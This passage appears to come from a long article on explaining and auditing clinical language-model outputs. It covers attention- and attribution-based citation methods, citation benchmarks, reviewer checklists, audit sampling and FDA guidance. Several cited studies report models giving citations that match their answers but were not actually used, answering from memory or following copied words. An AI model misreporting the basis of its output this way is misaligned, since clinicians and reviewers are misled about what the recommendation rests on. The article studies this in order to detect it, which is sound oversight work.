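*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, from December 2025, groups the matrix in four steps:

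1. Score each generated token against every token before it, in both the source and the generated text.
2. Split both texts into sentences and assign each token to its sentence.
3. For each pair of sentences, average all the scores between their tokens.
4. Set negative scores to zero, then rescale so that the scores for each generated sentence add up to 1.

The method also traces influence through earlier generated sentences. Suppose that a summary first gives a patient's low blood pressure and then adds that she was in shock. The first sentence gets 0.9 of its score from source sentence 1 and 0.1 from source sentence 2. The second gets 0.1 and 0.3 from them directly, and 0.6 from the first summary sentence. Its total scores are

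$$0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.64 \qquad 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.36$$

A display that used only the direct scores would rank source sentence 2 first. For a whole summary, the software computes all the totals at once as $Y = A(I - A)^{-1}$, where $A$ holds the rescaled scores and $I$ is the identity matrix.

Tracing influence in this way improved the results of all 120 deletion tests, which used maths problems, multi-step questions and lists of facts, but no clinical data. Average gains were 11% to 16%, but some were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185.

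Because of the rescaling, the totals over the source always add up to 1, even if the model invented the sentence, so clinicians can't use them to tell when a statement has no basis in the record.

### Finding the strongest source sentence for each token

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, use the attention weights that a model computes as it writes. Their method, ClinTrace, has these steps:

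1. Split the source into sentences.
2. For each generated token, average its attention to each source token over all the model's layers and heads (the parallel attention calculations within a layer).
3. Add up the averaged attention within each source sentence.
4. Link the generated token to the source sentence with the highest sum.
5. Cite every source sentence that at least a set share of the generated sentence's tokens link to.

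In symbols, the link for token $t$ is

$$\hat{s}(t) = \arg\max_{j} \sum_{i \in S_j} \bar{a}_t(i)$$

where $S_j$ is source sentence $j$ and $\bar{a}_t(i)$ is the averaged attention from token $t$ to source token $i$.

### A dose that disappears

Suppose that a model writes "Takes furosemide 40mg" from a record with two relevant sentences:

- **A:** "Furosemide continued"
- **B:** "Cardiology raised the dose to 40mg because of ankle swelling"

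The table gives invented scores, with "40mg" as one token.

| Generated token | A: "Furosemide" | A: "continued" | B: "40mg" | B: each of the other nine tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Takes" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| "furosemide" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| "40mg" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

The highest score, 0.70, links the dose to its source in B. But A has the higher average, 1.10/6 = 0.18 compared with 0.97/30 = 0.03 for B, because B's block contains 30 scores and nearly all are tiny. A clinician who follows the link to A finds "Furosemide continued" and no dose.

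ClinTrace links "Takes" and "furosemide" to source sentence A, and "40mg" to source sentence B with a sum of 0.79. One of the three tokens is therefore linked to B. At a threshold of 30%, the display cites both sentences, but at 50% it cites only A. In a 20-token summary sentence, the dose might be the only token linked to its source sentence, and any threshold above 5% would drop that citation.

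The software already links each token to its source, so it could show a separate source for every number in a summary. But such precise links are harder to get right. In Chu and colleagues' study of melanoma abstracts, the best model reached an F1 of 90.9% for citing sentences, while scores for marking phrases within those sentences ranged from 66.1% to 84.5%.

### Results on clinical summaries

Yan and colleagues tested ClinTrace on 1,603 chest X-ray reports from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-III data, and on 1,662 online conversations between doctors and patients, 257 of which included an image. The models were Qwen3-8B, a general model, and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which has extra medical training. They had to write a short impression from a report's findings or summarise a conversation.

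The table gives F1 for the cited source sentences on text-only cases. The baselines were citations requested from the model itself, sentences matched by embedding similarity, and sources picked at random.

| Method | Qwen3, X-ray | Qwen3, conversation | HuatuoGPT, X-ray | HuatuoGPT, conversation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ClinTrace | 92.2 | 88.5 | 97.2 | 94.1 |
| Model's own citations | 28.5 | 34.1 | 32.6 | 41.9 |
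| Similarity, model's own embeddings | 34.9 | 39.8 | 36.3 | 38.5 |
| Similarity, CLIP embeddings | 31.7 | 37.4 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| Random | 27.3 | 31.0 | 28.0 | 30.3 |

ClinTrace outperforms the baselines by a very large margin, but the baselines are surprisingly weak. Chu and colleagues got far better citations by prompting other models for them, so the margin may partly reflect how poorly these two small models follow citation instructions.

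The answer key also came from a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which listed the source sentences that each summary sentence drew on. Yan and colleagues checked 100 cases by hand but give no agreement rate. Claude saw only the texts, so the key shows which sentences match in content. A high F1 therefore means that attention points to matching text, and Yan and colleagues call the method "correlational, not causal".

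### Flagging sentences with weak links

If even a token's strongest source sentence has a low attention sum, the model may have written the token without clear evidence. Yan and colleagues combine the tokens' highest sums in each generated sentence into a groundedness score and flag the sentences with the lowest scores.

Claude judged that about 38% of each model's summary sentences were not fully supported by the source. For HuatuoGPT, the groundedness score distinguished fully supported sentences from the rest with an area under the ROC curve of 0.767, where 0.5 is chance. A simple measure of each sentence's similarity to the source did about as well, at 0.764. For Qwen3, similarity was clearly better than groundedness, at 0.697 versus 0.586.

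Withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of HuatuoGPT's sentences raised the share of supported sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. This would remove about 490 of the 1,150 flawed sentences, and more than a quarter of the remaining sentences would be flawed. The filter can help a clinician decide what to check first, but she still has to check the rest.

Yan and colleagues attribute HuatuoGPT's better result to its medical training, but the two models come from different generations of the Qwen family, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training. They also report the best of six ways of combining token scores for each model, and the method chosen this way may do less well on new records.

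Their examples, all from Qwen3, show two further weaknesses. The bare heading "IMPRESSION:" scored about as high as the best-supported sentences, although it contains no finding. Scores also tended to fall from the first sentence to the last, which Yan and colleagues link to attention spreading more thinly as the text gets longer. The invented claims came last in the two conversation examples, so a low score may partly reflect a sentence's position.

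A statement can have a correct citation and still be inaccurate. Among HuatuoGPT's sentences with exactly the right sources, only 63% were fully supported. In one Qwen3 example, the source describes fluid around the lungs that had decreased on the right and was unchanged on the left. The summary describes the fluid as "stable or decreased", which omits the difference between the two sides.

### How ArchEHR-QA scores citations

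ArchEHR-QA 2025, a public competition built on Soni and Demner-Fushman's dataset, scored sentence citations against human labels. Each system received a patient's question, a clinician's version of it and a note with numbered sentences, and had to write a short answer citing those sentences. Annotators had labelled each sentence in the note as essential, supplementary or not relevant.

*Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) gives the example of a patient who asks why he needed ERCP, a procedure to clear the bile ducts, instead of medication. Source sentences 1, 5, 6 and 7 are essential, 2 and 8 are supplementary, and 3 and 4 are not relevant. A sample answer cites sentences 1, 3, 7 and 8.

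| Scoring | Sentences that count | Correct citations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 1, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 7 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lenient | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 7, 8 | 75% | 50% | 60% |

The official score pools the counts from all cases before calculating F1. It does not depend on which statement each citation belongs to, so shuffling the citations within an answer would not change it. The sample answer states that medication alone may not clear the blockage and cites sentence 1. This citation counts as correct, although sentence 1 describes the blockage and the tube doctors inserted to drain it and does not mention treatment with medication.

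The best strict F1 was 58.8% under the final labels. Labelling was a matter of judgement, and clinicians who reviewed the dataset's first labels agreed with 77.1% of them. The competition's final revision of the labels lowered the strict F1 of one team, ArgHiTZ, from 60.5% to 50.1%.

Good citations can be added in a separate step after the answer is written. Soni and Demner-Fushman got their best citation score, 51.8%, by having Llama 4 write the answer first and then add citations. In *SzegedAI at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Nagy, Nyerges and colleagues (2025) had one instance of a model write an answer without citations and a second instance search the note for supporting sentences. This variant scored 46.9% on the 20 development cases. The sentences chosen by the second instance may help a reader, but they aren't evidence of what the first instance used.

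The 2026 ArchEHR-QA competition added a task in which systems must match each sentence of an answer to the note sentences that support it (*Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, 2026). But clinicians wrote those answers, so the task can't test what a model relied on when writing an answer.

### Support and use

A cited sentence supports a generated statement if the statement follows from it, which a clinician can check by reading both. Reading them can't establish whether the model used the cited sentence, meaning that the sentence's content affected what the model wrote.

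Suppose a summary of the endocarditis case states that the patient will receive six weeks of antibiotics and cites a sentence that gives the same duration. The citation supports the statement, but six weeks is a common course for endocarditis, so the model may have written it from general knowledge rather than from the cited sentence. If so, it could also write six weeks for a patient whose doctors chose four.

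To test whether the model used the record, a developer can change "six" to "four" throughout the record and generate the summary again. If the model now writes "four weeks", it used the record, but if it still writes "six weeks", it relied on something else. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this test on general questions that models answered from retrieved passages. They replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again.

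The share of answers that kept the original value ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these answers still included a citation. All six models were small by current standards, but within the Qwen family the rate tended to rise with size.

The test's results depend on how the developer edits the text. Abbas and colleagues at first left the passages' titles unchanged, which roughly doubled the measured rates. Pasted notes and medication lists in a medical record could have the same effect. The rate also depended on the size of the change. For one model, it was 4.6% when dates moved by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved by more than a century. A changed dose should therefore be one a doctor might prescribe.

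Abbas and colleagues tested software that judges whether a passage supports a claim, but its scores did not show whether a model had answered from memory or from the passages. They argue that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This explains ordinary use well, but in this test the passages had been edited and no longer contained the value the model gave from memory. A careful reader would have noticed the mismatch, so the software also failed at checking support.

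Leave-one-out scores for the passages worked only slightly better, with areas under the curve of 0.541 to 0.667. The best signal compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the disputed token, and averaged 0.79. The same kind of comparison averaged 0.67 to 0.70 when calculated over the whole sentence. Grouping tokens into sentences therefore hides some of the evidence that the model used the passages, just as it hides the source of a dose.

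Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words from a model's answer into a passage that it had not cited, then ran the model again. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage in 9% to 15% of cases, although the original source was still available. On a fourth set, based on web pages, it moved in 3%. Three models with further training that rewarded correct answers did no better overall.

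This shows that citations can follow matching words, but not that the model ignored its original source. Citations that follow matching words are still a concern for medical records, where so much text is copied. A citation could point to a later note that repeats a phrase instead of the note that recorded the finding.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone can't show whether a model used a source, and intervenes on the model's internal signals to find the components that affect its citations. This can help explain how a model cites, but a hospital can find out whether a summary will follow a changed dose by changing the dose in the source text and generating the summary again.

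There is less clinical evidence on whether models use their sources. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) sets up a related test with medical trials, replacing a treatment's name with an invented word, another medical term, a non-medical term or a toxic substance. A safe model might reasonably reject evidence that a poison works, so these replacements also test whether a model should follow its source at all.

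*Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) tested language models on questions about synthetic clinical notes after deleting the evidence for the answers. In its strictest test, the share of questions that one model answered fell from 75.6% to 27.7%. The same model had selected the cases for that test, which weakens the result. When the altered notes contained an explicit marker, such as an added sentence, the models responded mainly to the marker. A developer who deletes evidence to test whether a model uses it should therefore leave no sign of the deletion in the text.

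## What a reviewer can check, and how

Developers can edit a record and rerun the model, but a clinical coder usually has only the record, the predicted code and a few highlighted sentences. She can answer some questions about a highlight by reading, but others require software that reruns the model, and some can't be answered from a highlight at all.

### Checks by reading

Four questions need only the record, with its headings and dates.

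| Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|
| Is the sentence in the record, word for word? | Another model reworded it |
| Is it about this patient and this stay? | It is under "Family history", or someone pasted it from a 2019 note |
| Does it state a current finding? | "No vegetation seen" or "endocarditis, resolved" |
| Does it support this code? | It mentions only a heart murmur, which has many other causes |

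Software can answer the first question with an exact search. The others take judgement, but a trained coder can usually answer them in seconds if the display shows her the sentence in its original place.

These checks show whether the record supports the code, but not why the model predicted it. The sentence about MSSA bacteraemia, a new murmur and the infusion clinic passes all four, even though the prediction depended mostly on the words "infusion clinic".

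### Checks with a tool

To find out what the model used, the reviewer needs a button that removes or replaces text and reruns the same version of the model. She can then see whether the output changes more than it does when she alters random text of the same length, and whether one or two words account for the change. Rerunning the explanation method shows whether the same sentences rank highest.

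The tool measures the effects of only the changes that someone tries. If deleting "infusion clinic" sharply lowers the probability, the reviewer learns that those words matter in this record, but not whether "home antibiotics team" would have had the same effect.

### What no highlight can show

A highlight cannot show that the model understood the sentence. A reviewer can test whether the model uses a negation by deleting the "no", but a model that passes many such tests may still fail on a wording nobody tried.

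A reviewer cannot tell from a highlight that nothing else mattered. The model may also have used many sentences with less influence, or information outside the notes. For example, the intensive-care model by Bakumenko and colleagues combines notes with vital signs. In the median case, the notes had only about 37% of the influence on the combined prediction, so even a perfect display of the notes would leave out most of the influence.

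Software also cannot highlight text that isn't there, even though a missing test result may affect a prediction. A diagnosis that the model failed to predict usually has no highlights, so a coder who reads only the coloured sentences will not find it.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong outputs?

Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial published in JAMA in 2023 and described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read short case descriptions with chest X-rays and judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used.

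Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from deliberately biased ones. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. With the biased models, the difference of about 2 points between having heatmaps and not having them was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Heatmaps therefore probably did not undo all the harm, but they may have undone part of it.

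Other imaging work suggests that the prediction matters more than the explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain.

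These results apply only partly to text. A doctor cannot tell from a bright patch over a rib whether the model responded to bone density, the patient's age or something else. The words "St Mary's" are much easier to recognise as a bad reason for predicting death, so word highlights might help reviewers more than heatmaps do. But a sentence highlight puts the hospital's name in the same colour as "septic shock", which gives the reader a good medical reason to accept the output. The heatmaps of bone did not provide such a reason.

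More recent studies tested written explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short text and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and each of the other three saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or its step-by-step reasoning.

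Radiologists shown the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those shown only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. But when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the model's diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4% of cases) as with the diagnosis alone (30.6%). With the ranked list, 80.0% gave the model's first choice.

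So the gain probably did not come from better rejection of errors. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis, so the groups did not receive equally good advice. A regression that adjusted for this still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but the advantage was no longer significant when the team kept only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The figures for wrong advice also come from few cases, since at 80% accuracy only four of the 20 diagnoses were wrong.

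### When the evidence looks supportive

The closest of these studies to a coder's task used only text. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They first answered on their own, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They rated whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answer.

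Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 correct answers with wrong ones. The table shows how their behaviour varied with their ratings of the sources.

| What the physician did | At least one source rated supportive | No source rated supportive |
|---|---:|---:|
| Changed a wrong answer to CORA's correct one | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
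| Kept a correct answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Trusting a supported answer is usually sensible. In a subset of 192 questions, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found a supporting source and 65.8% when they did not. But when the answer was wrong and the source seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, even though they had already committed to an answer and had been instructed to judge the sources separately from CORA's correctness.

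The study does not prove that the sources caused these changes, because it did not randomly assign supportive sources. Finding CORA's answer persuasive may have led a physician to rate its sources more generously. The groups of 23 and 25 decisions are also small. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the reading checks, because a reviewer can do them carefully and accept a wrong output.

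Two other studies are more encouraging. They suggest that a reader can benefit from evidence without adopting the system's conclusion, although neither is about professional coders. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with different kinds of help from an AI system. Showing them only the evidence, alongside search results, was the only form of help that improved accuracy when the system's judgement was right and did not reduce it when the judgement was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that people reading radiology reports sometimes changed to the right answer after seeing an explanation of a wrong prediction.

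None of these studies compared token and sentence highlights on clinical notes, but they are a reason to design a display that makes bad evidence easy to notice and to test that display with outputs known to be wrong.

### A display with two levels

The first level should fit on one screen and show the top sentences with their signed scores. In an invented example for the endocarditis summary, the output is 0.05 at the baseline and 0.80 for the full record, so the scores have to account for a rise of 0.75.

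| Text | Score | Share of the rise | Strongest two words |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| "Treated for MSSA bacteraemia with fever and a new heart murmur… referred to the infusion clinic today." | +0.48 | 64% | **Warning:** "infusion", "clinic" (88% of the sentence's effect) |
| "Blood cultures grew MSSA in all four bottles." | +0.15 | 20% | "MSSA", "cultures" (55%) |
| "Echocardiogram showed no vegetation on any valve." | −0.06 | −8% | "no", "vegetation" (70%) |
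| The other 97 sentences | +0.15 | 20% | Not shown |
| Not accounted for by the scores | +0.03 | 4% | |
| Total | +0.75 | 100% | |

The last two rows before the total show the reviewer that the three sentences are not the whole explanation. The 97 hidden sentences have a net score of 0.15, but this could be the sum of +0.40 and −0.25, so the display should give the positive and negative totals separately. The final 0.03 is the gap between the sum of the scores and the real change in output. A large gap means the approximation is poor and the reviewer should not rely on the ranking.

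Shares of a net total can be confusing when evidence cancels. If the scores were +0.50 and −0.45, the shares would be 1,000% and −900%. Bakumenko and colleagues avoid this when they compare notes with vital signs, by dividing each contribution's absolute size by the sum of the absolute sizes:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{|c_i|}{\sum_j |c_j|}$$

These shares always add up to 100%, but they have no sign, so the display must show the direction separately. A developer can use either kind as long as the label identifies it.

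A simple starting rule is to show a warning when a sentence has more than ten words and its two strongest words account for at least 80% of its effect. The rule excludes shorter sentences because their two strongest words always account for a large share of the effect. A hospital should adjust both thresholds using its own records. Reviewers will soon ignore the warnings if half the sentences have one.

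Clicking on a sentence opens the second level, which shows the word scores, the heading, the date and author of the note, the text on either side and any copies elsewhere in the record. Listing copies together also addresses a complaint from clinicians in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, who wanted fewer repeated highlights. The button that removes or replaces text also belongs on this level.

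Bakumenko and colleagues built a similar display for intensive care. A clinician can see whether notes or vital signs contributed more, then open the ranked terms with a snippet of up to about 200 characters around the strongest ones. The system also marks cases in which the two sources conflict. These made up 16.1% of the test cases, and 27.9% of the patients in them died, compared with 3.8% when both sources indicated low risk, so a conflict is a good reason to look more closely. The team did not test the display with clinicians.

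### A review in order

The cheap checks should come first, and the reviewer should form an opinion of the evidence before she looks at its score.

1. **Open each top sentence in the record.** Check its wording, heading, date and patient.
2. **Look for negation and history.** Read the text on either side, especially where a line wraps.
3. **Decide whether the evidence supports the code.** Ask whether it would be enough if no model had suggested the code. If not, search the record for better evidence.
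4. **Look for evidence against the code.** Include sentences with negative scores and test results that are not highlighted.
5. **Read the warnings.** Open the word scores if a few words dominate, if the hidden sentences have a large share or if the code still seems doubtful.
6. **Test suspicious words.** Remove or replace them and see whether the output changes.
7. **Record two decisions.** One is whether the code is right, and the other is whether the model appears to have used a sound reason.

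The coder has to judge the code and its explanation separately, because a correct code can have a bad explanation. In the infusion-clinic case, she should accept code 421.0 if the record supports it. She should also report the words "infusion clinic" to whoever maintains the model, because recording only that the code was right would hide the shortcut.

A busy coder will not complete all seven steps for every code, so steps 1 to 3 are a reasonable minimum. An auditor should complete all seven for a smaller sample.

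### Confidence and difficulty

A hospital could also use the model's confidence to decide which cases need a full review. Popescu, Roitero and Della Mea (2026), in *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability*, studied this for a model that selects the underlying cause of death from a death certificate. The model was right 99.0% of the time. Its input was the standard titles of coded conditions, which are much tidier than a clinical note.

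Confidence is useful for this purpose only if it is calibrated, meaning that predictions with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. On average, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 1.40 percentage points. A standard correction reduced this to 1.13 but raised the largest gap in any confidence band from 30.91 to 42.17 points. Nearly all predictions had a confidence above 90%, so the average is a poor measure of calibration in the uncertain cases. Popescu and colleagues accept the larger gap because they would send those cases to a person anyway.

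They also scored the difficulty of each certificate by how much the model's gradients varied. The average score was highest for certificates with a condition that never appeared in training, and it fell as conditions became more common, so difficulty could help find unusual cases. Difficulty correlated only weakly (0.23) with the number of conditions on the certificate.

A model can be wrong even when it is highly confident. For diseases of the ear, the model was fully confident and always wrong, though only six certificates in the training and test data had such a cause of death. A model that has learned a shortcut may also be confident every time the shortcut appears, so a reviewer who checks only low-confidence cases could miss it.

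Popescu and colleagues show word scores from integrated gradients for three of their model's errors. In one, the model chose "vascular dementia, unspecified", a condition written on the certificate, but the coding rules required a more specific code. In another, two codes had the same title, and the model gave sensible weight to "driver" and "motor vehicle" but chose the wrong code. The scores looked odd only in the third, where they favoured the true cause over the one the model had predicted. A reviewer looking for odd scores would probably have caught only this last error. The study did not test any reviewers, and three examples cannot show how common each kind of error is.

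Sending doubtful cases to a person can lead to different errors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared 125 clinicians who saw inaccurate predictions with 134 whose system withheld them. Withholding the predictions reduced the harm overall, but it made clinicians more likely to undertreat patients who needed treatment, perhaps because some took the missing prediction as reassurance. A coding display should therefore show "not assessed, review needed" rather than leave the code out.

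### How many cases to audit

Suppose that 5% of a model's outputs depend on an irrelevant word. If an auditor draws $n$ outputs at random, the chance that none of them is a problem case is $0.95^n$. To have at least a 95% chance of drawing one, she needs

$$1 - 0.95^n \ge 0.95, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

so 59 cases are enough. On average, they will include about three problem cases.

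This assumes that the auditor recognises every problem case she draws. Suppose instead that she sees only sentence highlights, which reveal the irrelevant word in one problem case out of five. The rate she can detect falls from 5% to $0.05 \times 0.2 = 1\%$, and the same calculation gives 299 cases. The table adds an intermediate scenario, which could represent an auditor who has word scores but overlooks half of the irrelevant words.

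| Share of problem cases recognised | Detectable rate | Cases needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 5% | 59 |
| Half | 2.5% | 119 |
| One fifth | 1% | 299 |

The one-fifth share is an assumption. A hospital can estimate its own share by planting known shortcuts in a test model and counting how many its auditors find with each display. If the sentence display has this weakness, word scores save work unless each case takes more than five times as long to review with them.

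How much a clean audit shows also depends on how many problem cases the auditor can recognise. If she recognises every one and finds none among 59 cases, she can be 95% confident that the true rate of problem cases is below about 5%. If she recognises only one in five, the same result is compatible with a true rate of about 25%.

One suspicious output may be a fluke, so an auditor may want to see the same fault twice. If the fault affects 5% of cases, she needs 93 random cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least twice. If it affects only patients from one hospital, who make up 2% of the total, she needs 149 random cases to have a 95% chance of including even one of those patients. It is more efficient to draw extra cases from each hospital, clinic and note template, and to keep a separate random sample for estimating the overall rate.

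### Could a sentence highlight meet the FDA's criterion?

In the United States, some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria set by law. The fourth is that the software must let a health professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets this criterion in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that fails any of the criteria is a device subject to FDA oversight, but it is not banned.

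The criteria concern recommendations to health professionals about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. They matter more for a tool that suggests endocarditis to a doctor during a hospital stay than for one that suggests a billing code to a coder afterwards.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling:

- state the purpose, the intended users and the intended patients;
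- identify the medical information that the software uses as input;
- describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and on what data;
- show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected input.

A sentence highlight contributes mainly to the last of these. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its labelling explains the purpose, the users and the size of the training data. It still fails because the clinician cannot tell which information the software took from the record, whether the validation data were independent or which key variables influenced the recommendation. Highlights could help with the key variables, but the clinician would still lack the other two pieces of information.

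In its guidance, the FDA also wants developers to avoid information overload by putting the most relevant information first and making more detail available. The two-level display does this by showing ranked sentences first and word scores second, provided that the first level also warns about missing input and about words that dominate a sentence.

Even a good display cannot make an urgent alert meet the fourth criterion. The FDA considers a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision unlikely to have time to review the basis for an alert, and gives a sepsis alarm as an example of software that remains a device. The National Law Review reports that the 2026 guidance removed most of the earlier language on urgency from the third criterion and added urgency to the discussion of the fourth. The time a review takes is therefore relevant to whether software counts as a device.

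Faithfulness is the harder problem. The guidance calls for the basis of the recommendation but includes no test of whether the displayed variables are the ones the model used. A doctor who sees only the highlighted infusion-clinic sentence could therefore review the medical case for endocarditis and still miss most of what the recommendation was based on.

The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the criterion. A test of a highlight display should include wrong outputs whose highlighted sentences look convincing, and the main result should be how many of those outputs clinicians reject.
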